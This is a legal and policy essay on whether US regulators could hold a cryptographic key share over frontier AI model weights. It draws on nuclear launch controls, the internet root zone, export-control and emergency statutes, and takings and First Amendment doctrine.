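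In August Tulsi Gabbard, then the American director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand. By October newspapers were reporting a new order limited to British users, and Apple still did not offer the setting to new users in Britain. Without that setting, Apple keeps the keys to users' backups and can hand over the contents under a valid warrant. The dispute left British users with weaker protection, although officials never obtained a key of their own.

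The Apple case suggests that laws outside the key scheme could undermine it. A statute might give a regulator one share and the lab another, and forbid either to act alone. But if a different law let ministers secretly order the lab to keep a readable copy of the weights, the lab's share would protect nothing. Requiring a judge's approval may also be a weak safeguard, because the Apple order legally needed a judicial commissioner's approval and still reportedly reached people in other countries.

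### Missiles that needed two governments

Nuclear weapons provide the clearest examples of a government that could block a launch but not carry one out alone. From 1959 to 1963 the Royal Air Force operated sixty American-made Thor missiles at sites in eastern England. Britain owned the missiles, and the United States kept the warheads. A launch required a British officer and an American officer to turn separate keys. The British key started the launch, and the American key armed the warhead.

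This was close to a 2-of-2 key, since neither government could launch a nuclear-armed Thor without the other. Unlike NIST and the Treasury, the officers answered to different governments, so no single person could lawfully order both to turn their keys. The British veto covered only the Thor missiles, and the United States could still have fired weapons based elsewhere.

The United States was less careful with the bombs it supplied for allied aircraft. American forces were supposed to keep custody of the bombs until both governments approved their use. Harold Agnew, a weapons physicist who visited a base in Europe around 1960, later recalled seeing allied aircraft on alert with American bombs already loaded and no visible American control except a young sentry with a rifle.

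In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe. The United States kept the codes, and without the right one an allied crew that had both the bomb and the aircraft could not set off a nuclear explosion. Later locks disabled the weapon after several wrong codes. The allies kept a limited power to refuse, since their own pilots could decline to fly, but the United States could take the bombs back and use its own aircraft.

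Replacing a sentry with a lock resembles replacing a shutdown order with a required key share. The allied crew could have overpowered the sentry and broken the rule he enforced, but the lock would still have worked.

Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, wrote in 2004 that Air Force commanders who disliked the locks on missiles in the United States had set every code to eight zeros. The Air Force has denied that a launch ever depended on such a code. Whoever is right, a custodian can make a safeguard useless without removing it. A regulator would do this if it gave a lab consent with no conditions and no end date.

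Britain later accepted a promise instead of a key. When American cruise missiles arrived at Greenham Common in 1983, American crews controlled both the missiles and their warheads. Margaret Thatcher's government could have had a key if it had bought the missiles, but it declined. It relied on an understanding from the early 1950s that the two governments would jointly decide on any use of American bases in Britain in an emergency. Nobody had to test that promise, so we can't know whether it would have held.

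Nuclear locks have two advantages that a key to model weights would lack. Officers practised with the Thor keys but never had to fire a missile in war, so they could treat any real request as exceptional, while a regulator would have to spot an improper request among many routine ones. A warhead also cannot be copied, whereas weights decrypted once outside a secure enclave could be copied any number of times.

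### The internet's root zone

The closest precedent for a civilian regulator with a veto is the management of the internet's root zone, the master list of top-level domains such as .com and .uk. The list tells computers where to look up names ending in each domain. Until 2016, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, an office of the US Commerce Department, had to approve changes to it.

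A country that wanted to move its domain to new servers applied to ICANN, a non-profit organisation in California. ICANN checked the request and sent it to the Commerce Department. Once officials approved it, the company Verisign edited the list. The department described its role as clerical because it checked only whether ICANN had followed the procedure, not whether the change was a good idea.

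Officials could refuse any change, but it was less clear whether they could make one themselves. Verisign's agreement with the department required official direction for changes, and critics abroad worried that Washington could have a hostile country's domain removed. There is no public record of the department doing so.

The department did use its position to influence a decision. In 2005 ICANN was preparing to create .xxx, a domain for pornography, and the department received about 6,000 letters and emails, mostly opposed. An assistant secretary wrote to ICANN asking for more time to consider the objections. ICANN delayed, then rejected the domain, and did not approve it until 2011. Other governments had objected too, so the American letter may not have been decisive. But ICANN knew that the department would have to approve adding the domain, so it had reason to take the letter seriously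 even without a formal refusal. A lab would have the same reason to take seriously a similar letter from a regulator whose key share was required.

In March 2014, after Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance had increased foreign distrust, the department announced that it would give up its role. Four states sued to stop it, and a federal judge in Texas refused to intervene. The contract lapsed on 1 October 2016, and the list continued to work as before. Ending the role was simple because it rested on contracts. Before giving up a required share, a regulator would have to help create a new key or new shares that worked without it, or the lab would lose access to its model.

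The root zone also has a working threshold key, which is privately held. Since 2010 ICANN has used a cryptographic key to certify that the zone is genuine, and it keeps the equipment at two secure sites, in California and Virginia. Each site has seven assigned volunteers, and at least three of them must attend for ICANN to use the key there. A separate group of seven volunteers holds pieces of a backup, and any five can help restore it. US government officials do not need to take part.

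The volunteers meet for a ceremony about four times a year, and anyone can watch online. In February 2020 ICANN postponed a ceremony for several days because a safe would not open. The delay did no harm because ICANN prepares signatures months in advance. If an AI lab's permission to run its model had depended on that ceremony and expired that week, the lab would have had to stop the model until someone opened the safe. Labs under such a system would therefore need to request renewals well ahead of time.

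### Power to refuse and power to act

The table sorts these arrangements by the two powers that matter for a key share. In the Thor row, each government held something the other needed, so either can count as the outside party.

| Arrangement | Could the outside party act without the owner? | Could it stop the owner? | Closest design for model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipper: NIST and the Treasury | Yes, together | No | Agencies that hold enough shares to decrypt without the lab |
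| Thor: Britain and the United States | No | Yes, either government | 2-of-2 key held by a lab and a regulator |
| American bombs on allied aircraft: the host country | No | Only on its own aircraft | Regulator that controls one data centre but no required share |
| Root zone: the Commerce Department | Possibly, by directing Verisign | Yes | Required regulator share for changes, with a contractor that also answers to the regulator |

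Thieves and officials may both be drawn to a power that works without the owner's involvement, and they can use it in secret. Clipper's critics feared this kind of misuse, and the Greek intruders carried it out through a system built for lawful wiretaps. A thief would gain much less from stealing a share that gives only a veto, because he could block the use of a model but could not read its weights without the other shares.

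An official who holds a veto can influence the owner without using it, a danger that the .xxx dispute illustrates. The nuclear cases are less informative about this danger because the allies rarely needed each other's consent for anything that made money. A lab would need a regulator's consent to earn most of its income, so the regulator would have more influence over the lab than the Commerce Department had over ICANN.

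These precedents support an arrangement like Thor's, in which the lab and the government each hold a share and neither can act alone. But Thor depended on two governments that could not give each other orders. A lab is subject to its government's laws, and if officials can compel it to contribute its share, the government can in effect act alone, as it could under Clipper.

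## What existing American law would allow

No American statute mentions a key share for AI weights, so officials who wanted one today would have to rely on a law written for another purpose. Once the government held a share, officials might also use such a law to make the lab contribute its own.

The table gives a verdict on whether each statute that officials might try would let them force a lab to encrypt its weights under a divided key and give a federal body a share of that key.

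| Statute | What it controls | Could officials use it to compel a share? |
|---|---|---|
| Export Control Reform Act (2018) | Technology that leaves the country or reaches foreign persons | Probably, for copies going abroad; probably not, for Americans' use at home |
| Defense Production Act (1950) | Orders and supplies for national defence | Doubtful, though officials could demand information about the weights |
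| International Emergency Economic Powers Act (1977) | Foreign dealings during a declared emergency | Very unlikely |
| Atomic Energy Act (1954) | Nuclear materials and weapons data | No, except perhaps for a model that contains weapons data |
| Invention Secrecy Act (1951) | Inventions in patent applications | No |

### What counts as an export

The Export Control Reform Act gives the President broad power over exports with both civilian and military uses. Unlike earlier export laws, it has no expiration date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies it through regulations.

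Those regulations cover physical goods and also "technology", meaning information necessary to develop, produce or use an item. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* defines a "release" of technology as an inspection or exchange that reveals it to a foreign person. Citizens and lawful permanent residents are not foreign persons. A release inside the United States is a "deemed export" to the person's home country. If a French engineer on a work visa opens a weights file in San Francisco, the law treats the lab as having sent the technology to France.

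Most exports need no licence. An export needs one when the department lists the item, or when another rule covers the buyer, the destination or the use. In January 2025 a Biden administration rule created listing 4E091, which covered the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. In May, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule. In April 2026 the printed regulations still contained a provision on foreign-made weights that referred to the listing, so the department had apparently not finished removing it.

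An "is informed" letter does not depend on a listing. The Act allows the department to tell people "individually by specific notice" that they need a licence.

### Weights and answers

Weights fit these definitions much better than the use of a model over the internet does. Rozenshtein calls them the "cleanest fit" for export control because they are the technology itself. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* agrees that giving someone access to weights is probably a release. A customer who types a question receives only an answer, not the model's weights, architecture or source code. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology is not a release because it reveals nothing, and BIS has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules.

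Members of the House seem to have thought the law needed changing. In January 2026 they passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology.

The government could reply that a foreign rival can copy much of a model's ability by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. But the regulations exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer executes, from the deemed export rule, even though a determined engineer can work backwards from it to the source code. Rozenshtein suggests another argument, that an answer might itself be controlled technology if it contained information necessary for building a cyberweapon. That could justify controlling particular answers, but it is a weak basis for barring foreigners from a whole model.

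Nobody can learn how a model works by reading its weights, so a lab could argue that they resemble object code and that its foreign staff may therefore handle them without a licence. The 2025 listing classed weights as technology, but it has been withdrawn, so a court would have to decide the question. Sending weights abroad is an export whether they count as technology or as object code.

### A share as a licence condition

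The Act lets the department attach "conditions or restrictions" to a licence and "require measures for compliance". Suppose a lab needs a licence to load its weights in a data centre in Norway. The department could grant the licence on condition that the lab encrypt that copy under a 2-of-2 key, with BIS holding one share and consenting for 90 days at a time. The condition would serve an ordinary purpose of export control, preventing diversion to anyone the licence does not cover. A court would probably uphold the condition.

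The export regulations apply to decryption keys. A lab that sends encrypted weights abroad is not exporting them if it uses strong end-to-end encryption, the weights are unclassified and it does not intentionally store them in certain countries, including China and Russia. But if the recipient would need a licence to receive the weights, the lab needs a comparable one before knowingly giving the recipient the key. The law therefore already controls the release of the key, which is the step a regulator holding a share would have to consent to.

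The exemption for encrypted transfers applies only if the lab does not give any third party "the means of decryption". BIS could reasonably decide that one required share does not count, since it reveals nothing alone. In a 2-of-3 arrangement, however, the regulator and the custodian could decrypt the weights together, so the lab might lose the exemption by giving them their shares. BIS could remove the uncertainty by amending its rule.

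Export law is much less useful against a lab's leaders. Under the same regulations, moving technology between American sites or passing it to another American is not an export. An executive who is a citizen could copy the weights from California to Texas, or run them privately for a year, without needing a licence to which the government could attach conditions.

Officials might try to control domestic copies through the lab's foreign staff. If foreign engineers needed a licence to work on the weights, the department could grant one only to a lab that put every copy under a shared key. The lab would have a good argument that a condition on Americans' use of a model in America has nothing to do with exports. The Act also contains a general power to take "any other action as is necessary", but only to carry out the export law, so it probably would not authorise the condition.

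The Act would also restrain the official who held the share. The US Code's *Administration of export controls* requires the department to decide on licences quickly and tell applicants why it has refused them. Congress added that decisions should generally take no more than 30 days, but this is not binding. The department may not charge a fee for considering an application, so it would have to pay for guarding its share itself. An official who withheld a share without explanation would be treating the lab worse than the licensing procedure allows, although the lab might struggle to enforce its rights in court.

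### Was the June letter lawful?

The letter Anthropic received in June 2026 tested how far officials can take these rules. *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report in News Times based on a copy of the letter, says Anthropic needed a licence "until further notice" to export either model to any destination, or to transfer it to any "foreign person" wherever located. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties if the company disobeyed.

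Lutnick cited two provisions, and critics doubt that either supports what he did. One is a regulation on exports for military-intelligence purposes, which covers only certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. His letter required licences for all foreign nationals, including those from countries the regulation does not cover, such as Canada. Lutnick also did not identify a military-intelligence use for the models.

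The other provision allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office, two House Democrats and two House Republicans asked Lutnick whether he had followed the consultation and public notice process that Congress requires for such controls and, if not, what authority he had to skip it. They also asked what the factual basis for the order was and whether the department had tested other companies' models against the same standard.

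The objection to the letter's worldwide scope seems the strongest, because it rests on the plain terms of the regulation that Lutnick cited. The objection that using a hosted model is not a release is nearly as strong. If the department had written a narrower letter, neither objection would have freed Anthropic to send its weights abroad, or probably to show them to foreign staff. A court that struck down the June order might therefore still leave the department able to control the weights themselves.

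Anthropic did not challenge the letter in court, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, sued in Washington on 23 June. Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models* reported that Legion makes tools for lawyers and employs Canadian developers who work from Canada. Legion said it had instantly lost the tool at the centre of its product. It asked the judge to cancel the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction, according to The Next Web (2026).

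Legion LegalTech's complaint argues that the order exceeded the department's powers under the export law, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Legion had little choice but to argue this, because Congress exempted decisions under the Export Control Reform Act from the general statute that lets people challenge unreasonable agency decisions. A plaintiff has to show that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution, which is harder than showing that their reasons were weak.

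No ruling in Legion's case is publicly known, so the legality of the letter remains undecided and the next lab to receive one will have no precedent to rely on. The department withdrew the controls a week after Legion sued, which probably left the judge with no live dispute. Courts sometimes continue with a case when the government could easily repeat what it did, and Legion's chief executive said he sued because he feared officials would do the same to another company.

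The end of the dispute suggests that the government might obtain a key share without imposing a formal condition. When Lutnick eased the controls on 26 June, he noted that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "releases" as well as standards, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). A lab that wanted controls on its models eased could likewise promise a key share, without a judge deciding whether the department could have demanded one.

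### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act during the Korean War so that the President could direct industry towards military needs. He can require a company to accept a government order, and to fill it before its other orders, if he considers the order "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". He can also allocate materials, services and facilities for the same purpose.

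To get a key share this way, officials would have to describe it as something the government was ordering, perhaps a "secure custody service" in which the lab encrypts its weights and delivers one share. The lab would answer that Commerce Department rules let a company reject an order for an item it does not supply or a service it does not perform, and that it sells the use of its models, not control over them. The department could change those rules, and the Act requires only that a company be capable of filling the order, as a lab would be. But a court seems unlikely to accept that getting a permanent veto over a company's main product counts as a purchase.

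An order for the use of a model fits the Act better. In February 2026, during the contract dispute with Anthropic, Hegseth reportedly threatened to invoke the Act to make the company supply its model on the Defense Department's terms. The government designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk instead. If such an order were valid, a lab holding one share of a 2-of-2 key would have to contribute it to comply. The Act could therefore be used more easily to override a lab's veto than to give a regulator one.

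Officials have stronger legal authority to collect information. The Act lets the President require reports and inspect records and premises when necessary to administer it. In 2023 President Biden used this power to order developers of the most capable models to report who owned and possessed the weights and how they protected them. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. A future president could require the same information again, and also ask how many copies exist and who holds the keys. The reports would help auditors far more than key holders, because they would tell officials about the weights without letting them block their use.

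Congress has to renew most of the Act's powers every few years. The renewal it passed in 2018 ran until 30 September 2025, and the threat in February 2026 suggests that officials believed the powers were still in force. Any lab that received an order would first check whether the latest extension covered the order.

### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the President act against an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from abroad. After declaring an emergency, he can block or regulate dealings in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. Presidents mostly use the Act for sanctions. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already restrict some cloud services.

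That power might support an order to keep foreigners away from a model, but it is a poor basis for giving an American agency a share of an American company's key. Officials could argue that the company's foreign investors have an interest in the weights, but that argument would apply to much of American business, and a court would probably see that as a reason to reject it. Congress also barred the President from using the Act to control "informational materials", such as books and films. Legion has argued that Fable falls within that exception. The Export Control Reform Act contains the same limit.

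In *Learning Resources v. Trump*, decided in February 2026, the Supreme Court rejected a broad reading of the emergency law. The President had imposed tariffs on most imports under his power to "regulate" importation. Six justices held that "regulate" did not include the power to tax imports, which the Constitution gives to Congress. Governments have used tariffs to regulate trade for centuries, so if the word does not cover tariffs, it is very unlikely to cover requiring a developer to hand over a share of a decryption key.

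### Nuclear materials and secret patents

The Atomic Energy Act gives the government the kind of control that supporters of a government key share want over model weights. Nobody may possess enriched uranium or plutonium without a licence, and federal inspectors check on licence holders. Regulators can extend these rules to other materials, but only those "capable of releasing substantial quantities of atomic energy", which excludes model weights.

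The Act's rules on information are more promising. "Restricted Data" includes all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, and it is secret from the moment anyone creates it. In 1979 the government used this rule to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, though the writer had relied on unclassified sources. The government dropped the case after other publications printed similar material.

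If a model could give an accurate bomb design, officials might claim that its weights contain Restricted Data under the Atomic Energy Act. No agency is known to have made that claim. It would bar staff without a security clearance from working on the model, and the lab might have to hand over or destroy the weights. The Act would not cover an equally capable model whose makers had removed nuclear information from its training data. It is mainly useful here as an example of how plainly Congress writes when it wants the government to control a dangerous technology.

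The Invention Secrecy Act applies when someone files for a patent. If a defence agency decides that publishing the application would harm national security, the patent office must order that the invention "be kept secret". Labs do not put their weights in patent applications, and a lab could avoid a secrecy order on a training method by not applying for a patent. Even if an order were issued, it would only stop the inventor from disclosing the invention and would not give officials custody of anything.

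### Two limits on stretching old laws

A president could order labs to hand over a share without relying on these statutes, but *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952) is the main obstacle. That April, with a strike about to stop steel production during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his Secretary of Commerce, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. The owners sued. Truman's lawyers relied on his duties as President and commander-in-chief, not on a statute, and the Supreme Court ruled against him by six to three. Justice Hugo Black wrote that a president's power to issue such an order must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution.

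Courts now mostly follow Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion. He thought a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the president acts against its will. The steel seizure fell in the weakest category because Congress had considered letting presidents seize plants in labour disputes and decided against it.

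Congress has not refused to create a key share, so an order imposing one would fall into Jackson's uncertain middle group. The President would have a much stronger case for responding to a sudden emergency, such as a model attacking power stations, than for creating a permanent system. Just Security argues that courts would quickly stop a mandatory permit scheme for AI models if it had no plausible basis in a statute. The June executive order cites no such statute and disclaims any licensing requirement, which would make it awkward for the administration to claim now that it had the power all along.

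The other limit, the major questions doctrine, applies when officials do cite a statute. An agency that claims a power of vast economic and political significance needs clear authority from Congress, and general wording is not enough. The Supreme Court applied the doctrine by name in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), when it held that a rarely used section of the Clean Air Act did not let the Environmental Protection Agency push power companies from coal to other sources.

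A rule giving BIS a share in every frontier lab's key would invite the same objection. The industry is worth trillions of dollars, Congress is debating how to regulate it, and officials would be relying on a general phrase about licence conditions. The government would answer that courts should defer more on national security. Justice Brett Kavanaugh has argued that the doctrine should not apply to foreign affairs. But in the tariff case, three of the six justices in the majority applied it to a trade measure that the President had defended on national-security grounds. The other three thought ordinary statutory interpretation was enough to decide the case, so the doctrine's reach in this field is unsettled.

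Both limits become stronger as a scheme grows. A court might well accept a shared key as a condition for sending one model to one foreign data centre, because that would look like ordinary licensing, but it would be much less likely to accept shared keys for all frontier weights in the country.

### Custody by contract

A lab can voluntarily give the government a key share without any new law. The most natural place to start is a contract in which the government is the customer. The Defense Department could require that the copy of a model on its classified network be encrypted under a key it shares with the lab, so that moving the copy would require the consent of both. The department would probably resist giving the lab a share, though, because the lab could refuse to renew permission if officials broke limits on how the model was used.

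Procurement law lets an agency include restrictive conditions in a purchase only as far as its own needs or a statute require. A shared key for the copy the government uses would meet that test easily. A shared key for every model the company makes, including those it sells to schools and banks, would be much harder to justify. When President Biden required federal contractors' staff to be vaccinated against Covid-19 in 2021, several appeals courts blocked the order because the general law on federal purchasing did not clearly authorise it.

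The government's other leverage over contractors is also limited. After the talks with Anthropic failed, the President and Hegseth told every agency to stop using the company's products permanently and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. The judge called the record offered to justify these steps "slim" in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). She ruled that the supply-chain designation was retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism of the government's position in the negotiations, according to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*.

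That ruling would help a lab that refused a key share and then lost far more than one contract, but it would not oblige the government to buy from the lab. It also does not settle the dispute. Anthropic brought a separate challenge in the federal appeals court in Washington, which declined in April to suspend the designation (News Anyway, *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks*, 2026). A lab may also win too late for the ruling to matter. In its March complaint, Anthropic estimated that the ban put hundreds of millions of dollars of private contracts at risk in the near term (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

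A second voluntary route is to extend the testing agreements under which CAISI already evaluates the major labs' models before release. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, notes that CAISI has examined what models can do with their safeguards removed, so labs already trust it with dangerous versions. Labs could add a clause giving CAISI a share of the key to the copy under test, similar to the British trial, in which both sides had to approve each test. The agreement could later cover the lab's main copy. Hoefer also notes that no published standard links CAISI's findings to consequences. Without one, CAISI staff would have no agreed basis for giving or refusing consent.

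A voluntary share is weakest against the lab's leaders, whom it is meant to restrain. They can decline to sign, let the agreement expire, or encrypt the weights again under their own key. If they broke the agreement, a court would normally award money, and the government would struggle to show what the lost veto had been worth. A judge could order them to honor the agreement, but perhaps not before they had finished using the model. Requiring long notice of withdrawal, perhaps a year, would help, especially if the enclave's software enforced it. Leaders who planned to misuse a model would then have to announce their withdrawal well in advance.

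Labs might also feel unable to refuse a key-share agreement. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) advises companies that the June order includes no penalty for staying out of its voluntary framework, but that staying out may put them at a disadvantage in winning government contracts or becoming trusted partners. Officials could offer key sharing on the same terms. If a lab signed, the agreement would be legal, and the public would have no way to tell whether the lab had wanted it.

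### Whether the Hawley and Blumenthal bill would reach weights

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, would go further than any statute now in force. It would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, the same threshold as the withdrawn export listing. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that developers would have to provide their code, training data and model weights on request. No developer could deploy a covered model or publish its weights without complying, and the penalty would be at least $1 million a day.

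The bill would give the department a copy of the weights instead of a key share. If the lab delivered readable weights, it could not veto what the department did with them. The lab's executives could keep using their own copy, because the ban covers only deployment.

The department might be able to satisfy the bill with less. Developers would have to hand over what the department needs for an evaluation, and officials could decide that running tests on encrypted weights inside an enclave was enough, though the reported text doesn't require them to choose that method. The bill would also have the department recommend a permanent system of oversight to Congress within 360 days, including licensing procedures and options as drastic as nationalisation. The department could recommend shared custody of weights, but Congress would have to pass another law to create it.

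## Constitutional limits and what a new statute would have to say

If Congress required labs to give a regulator a key share, a lab could no longer object that officials had read an older law too broadly. It would have to argue that the Constitution forbids the share or limits how officials may use it. Its strongest objections would concern property, speech, searches and fair procedure. None of them clearly rules out a share that gives only a veto, but courts would probably strike down a law that let officials withhold consent indefinitely and without giving reasons.

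### Whether a veto takes the lab's property

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use. Closely guarded weights would probably count as property, since the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984) that trade secrets can. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on the health and safety data it needed to register pesticides with the Environmental Protection Agency. Congress then let the agency use such data when judging rivals' applications, and publish much of it. The Court reasoned that the right to keep others out is central to a trade secret, so an owner loses the property once others may use the secret.

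A government that appropriates property, for itself or for someone else, always has to pay. If it only restricts what the owner does with the property, courts weigh the cost to the owner, the owner's reasonable expectations and the character of the government's action, and the owner usually loses. During the Second World War, the US government closed gold mines and owed their owners nothing, but it had to pay when it seized a coal mine to avert a strike.

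*Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) concerned a rule that required raisin growers to set aside part of their crop for the government, 47% in one year. The Supreme Court held that this was a taking, even though growers might later share in the proceeds. It accepted that a limit on raisin sales might have cost them as much, but it would have judged such a limit by the more lenient test.

In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court extended the strict rule to a right of entry. California let union organisers onto farms for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. Six justices held that the state had appropriated the growers' right to keep people out, and that the limited hours affected only how much it owed. The three dissenters thought the state had merely regulated that right.

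A lab could compare a required key share to the raisins that growers had to set aside for the government in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture*, because officials would permanently hold something the lab needs to open its own file. The government could answer that its share of a 2-of-2 key is a random number created when the key was divided. The share reveals nothing about the weights, and officials cannot use it to run or sell the model. The lab keeps its file but cannot use it in certain ways, like the owners of the gold mines closed by wartime order in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* The government has the better argument, because a veto gives it no use of the property.

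The government would have a much weaker defence against a takings claim if its agencies held enough shares to decrypt the weights without the lab. A standing right to decrypt looks like the union organisers' right to enter farms in *Cedar Point*. One of the growers in that case had turned the organisers away, but its claim still succeeded because the rule entitled them to enter. A lab might therefore demand compensation as soon as such a law took effect, before anyone had decrypted anything. But the lab could still lose, because the Supreme Court has applied the strict rule to land and goods, and it used a more lenient test for trade secrets in *Monsanto*.

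Congress could reduce the risk that a court finds a taking by making the key share a condition of a licence. The Supreme Court held that the Environmental Protection Agency's use of pesticide data submitted from October 1978 was not a taking, because companies knew how the agency might use the data when they handed it over in exchange for permission to sell. *Cedar Point* kept this exception for conditions that address the risk the licence is meant to control and are roughly proportionate to it, and gave inspections of nuclear material as an example. A key share meant to prevent secret copying clearly addresses that risk, but proportionality would be harder to show if audits would work almost as well.

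*Horne* limits the exception because the government cannot treat an ordinary activity like selling raisins as a special privilege. The Court remarked that raisins, unlike pesticides, are not dangerous. A judge would have to decide whether a frontier model is more like raisins or pesticides, so Congress would need to put evidence of the model's danger on the record.

The pesticide law guaranteed confidentiality between 1972 and 1978, and the Supreme Court held that breaking that guarantee could be a taking. A lab that gave officials early access to a model under a promise of secrecy could make the same claim if a later law let those officials decrypt their copy for other purposes.

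Winning a takings claim would not stop the scheme. The Supreme Court held that Monsanto could sue for money but could not have the pesticide law suspended. A court would base compensation on the difference between the model's value with and without the government's key share. If a model earns $20 million a day and each year there is a 5% chance that officials will wrongly delay it for 30 days, the expected loss is $30 million a year, which a determined administration would be willing to pay. If officials decrypted and used the weights, the government might owe close to the model's full value, but the payment would not make the weights secret again.

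### Whether weights are speech

The First Amendment is a bigger threat to the scheme, because courts are harsher on requirements to get permission before speaking than on almost any other regulation. No court is known to have decided whether weights are speech. The closest rulings concern encryption software.

In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. Officials told him he needed an export licence because the law classed encryption software as a munition. In *Bernstein v. US Department of Justice* (1999), two of three appeals judges held that the program's source code was speech, since cryptographers use code to explain ideas to one another. The court then agreed to rehear the case, which cancelled the ruling, and the government loosened its rules before the rehearing. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), brought by a law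 professor who wanted to post encryption programs on his website, another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code even though the code also makes a computer do something.

People write and read source code, but nobody can read model weights. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, relies on this difference and describes weights as mainly instructions for a machine. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), which assesses how labs might challenge a licensing law, likewise concludes that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights.

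Others start from what a model produces. An essay in Lawfare argues that language models are models of expressive activity and have a clear claim to be "pure speech", which would subject restrictions on them to the strictest review. In *AI + 1A*, a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, Barthold (2026) argues that Americans have a right to receive ideas whatever their source, and that a lab makes protected editorial choices when it selects training data and sets a model's guardrails.

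The counterargument is that a machine has no thoughts to express. Alexander Tsesis, a law professor at Florida State, thinks a model's lack of consciousness bears on whether the First Amendment covers its output at all, according to the abstract of his paper in Legal Theory Blog's *Tsesis on Algorithmic Models and the Freedom of Speech* (2026). Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* gives the example of ChatGPT naming Paul as the best Beatle, an opinion that everyone at OpenAI might reject, but accepts that some laws on weights could be unconstitutional. The law professor Peter Salib reaches a similar position by comparing AI output to loudspeakers, which help people speak but get weaker protection than speech itself.

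The strength of a lab's First Amendment claim may depend on what the regulator blocks by withholding its key share. A lab that wants to publish its weights is close to Bernstein's position. A lab that wants to move an encrypted file to its own second data centre isn't communicating with anyone, so its claim is weak. Loading a model to serve the public falls somewhere in between, because a refusal cuts millions of people off from the model's answers.

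If a court found that the statute involved some speech, it would probably apply the test from the case of David O'Brien, who burned his draft card in 1966 to protest the Vietnam War. As FIRE's *What can burning a draft card teach us about agentic AI?* explains, the Supreme Court upheld his conviction because the government was punishing him for destroying the card, not for his message. Under that test, a law must serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing expression and restrict speech no more than that interest requires. Giving a regulator a key share to prevent secret copying could pass, though a lab would argue that audits and shutdown orders restrict less speech. A regulator's refusal to use its share because of the model's political answers would almost certainly fail.

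### Why a silent veto resembles censorship

A prior restraint stops someone from speaking before a court has decided whether the speech is lawful. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a Baltimore cinema owner showed a film without first submitting it to the state's censors. The Supreme Court held that a censor must either approve a film or go to court within a short, fixed time. The censor must then prove that the law does not protect the film, and the court must decide promptly.

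The encryption rules failed in Bernstein's case for similar reasons. Officials had 90 days to decide on an application or refer it to the President, but no deadline applied after that, and courts could not review a refusal. A regulator that can withhold its share without having to answer would have the same power.

A key share also removes a defence that ordinary licences leave open. In 1963 the minister Fred Shuttlesworth led a civil rights march in Birmingham, Alabama, without the permit the city required. In 1969 the Supreme Court overturned his conviction, holding that someone who faces an unconstitutional licensing law may ignore it and speak. A lab that needs a regulator's key share to use its model weights cannot proceed without it, even if the requirement is unconstitutional.

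Courts require fewer procedural safeguards when a licence doesn't depend on what the applicant says. In *City of Littleton v. Z.J. Gifts* (2004), the Supreme Court accepted ordinary court procedures for reviewing adult bookshop licence decisions because the city applied neutral criteria that left officials little discretion. A law giving regulators key shares might qualify for the same treatment if its criteria were equally neutral and left officials as little discretion. A court is likely to demand more of the *Freedman* safeguards if the law gives officials more discretion.

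Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, published in Lawfare in October, thinks it unclear whether weights are speech, but would build First Amendment protections into any licensing scheme without waiting for a court to decide. Dog Shirt Daily's *A Great Molasses Flood Update* quotes his reason. If the government lost in court, it might be unable to regulate the release of weights at all for some time, and if it won, the public would face a power with few checks. He was writing about openly published models, but the reasoning applies at least as well to a key share. The safeguards may keep a court from striking down the law if weights are speech, and would burden the government little if they are not.

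### Whether holding a share is a search

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. Holding a share is very unlikely to be a search, because officials can't learn anything about the weights from the share alone. Using it to decrypt and study the model without the lab's consent would be a search and would normally require a warrant.

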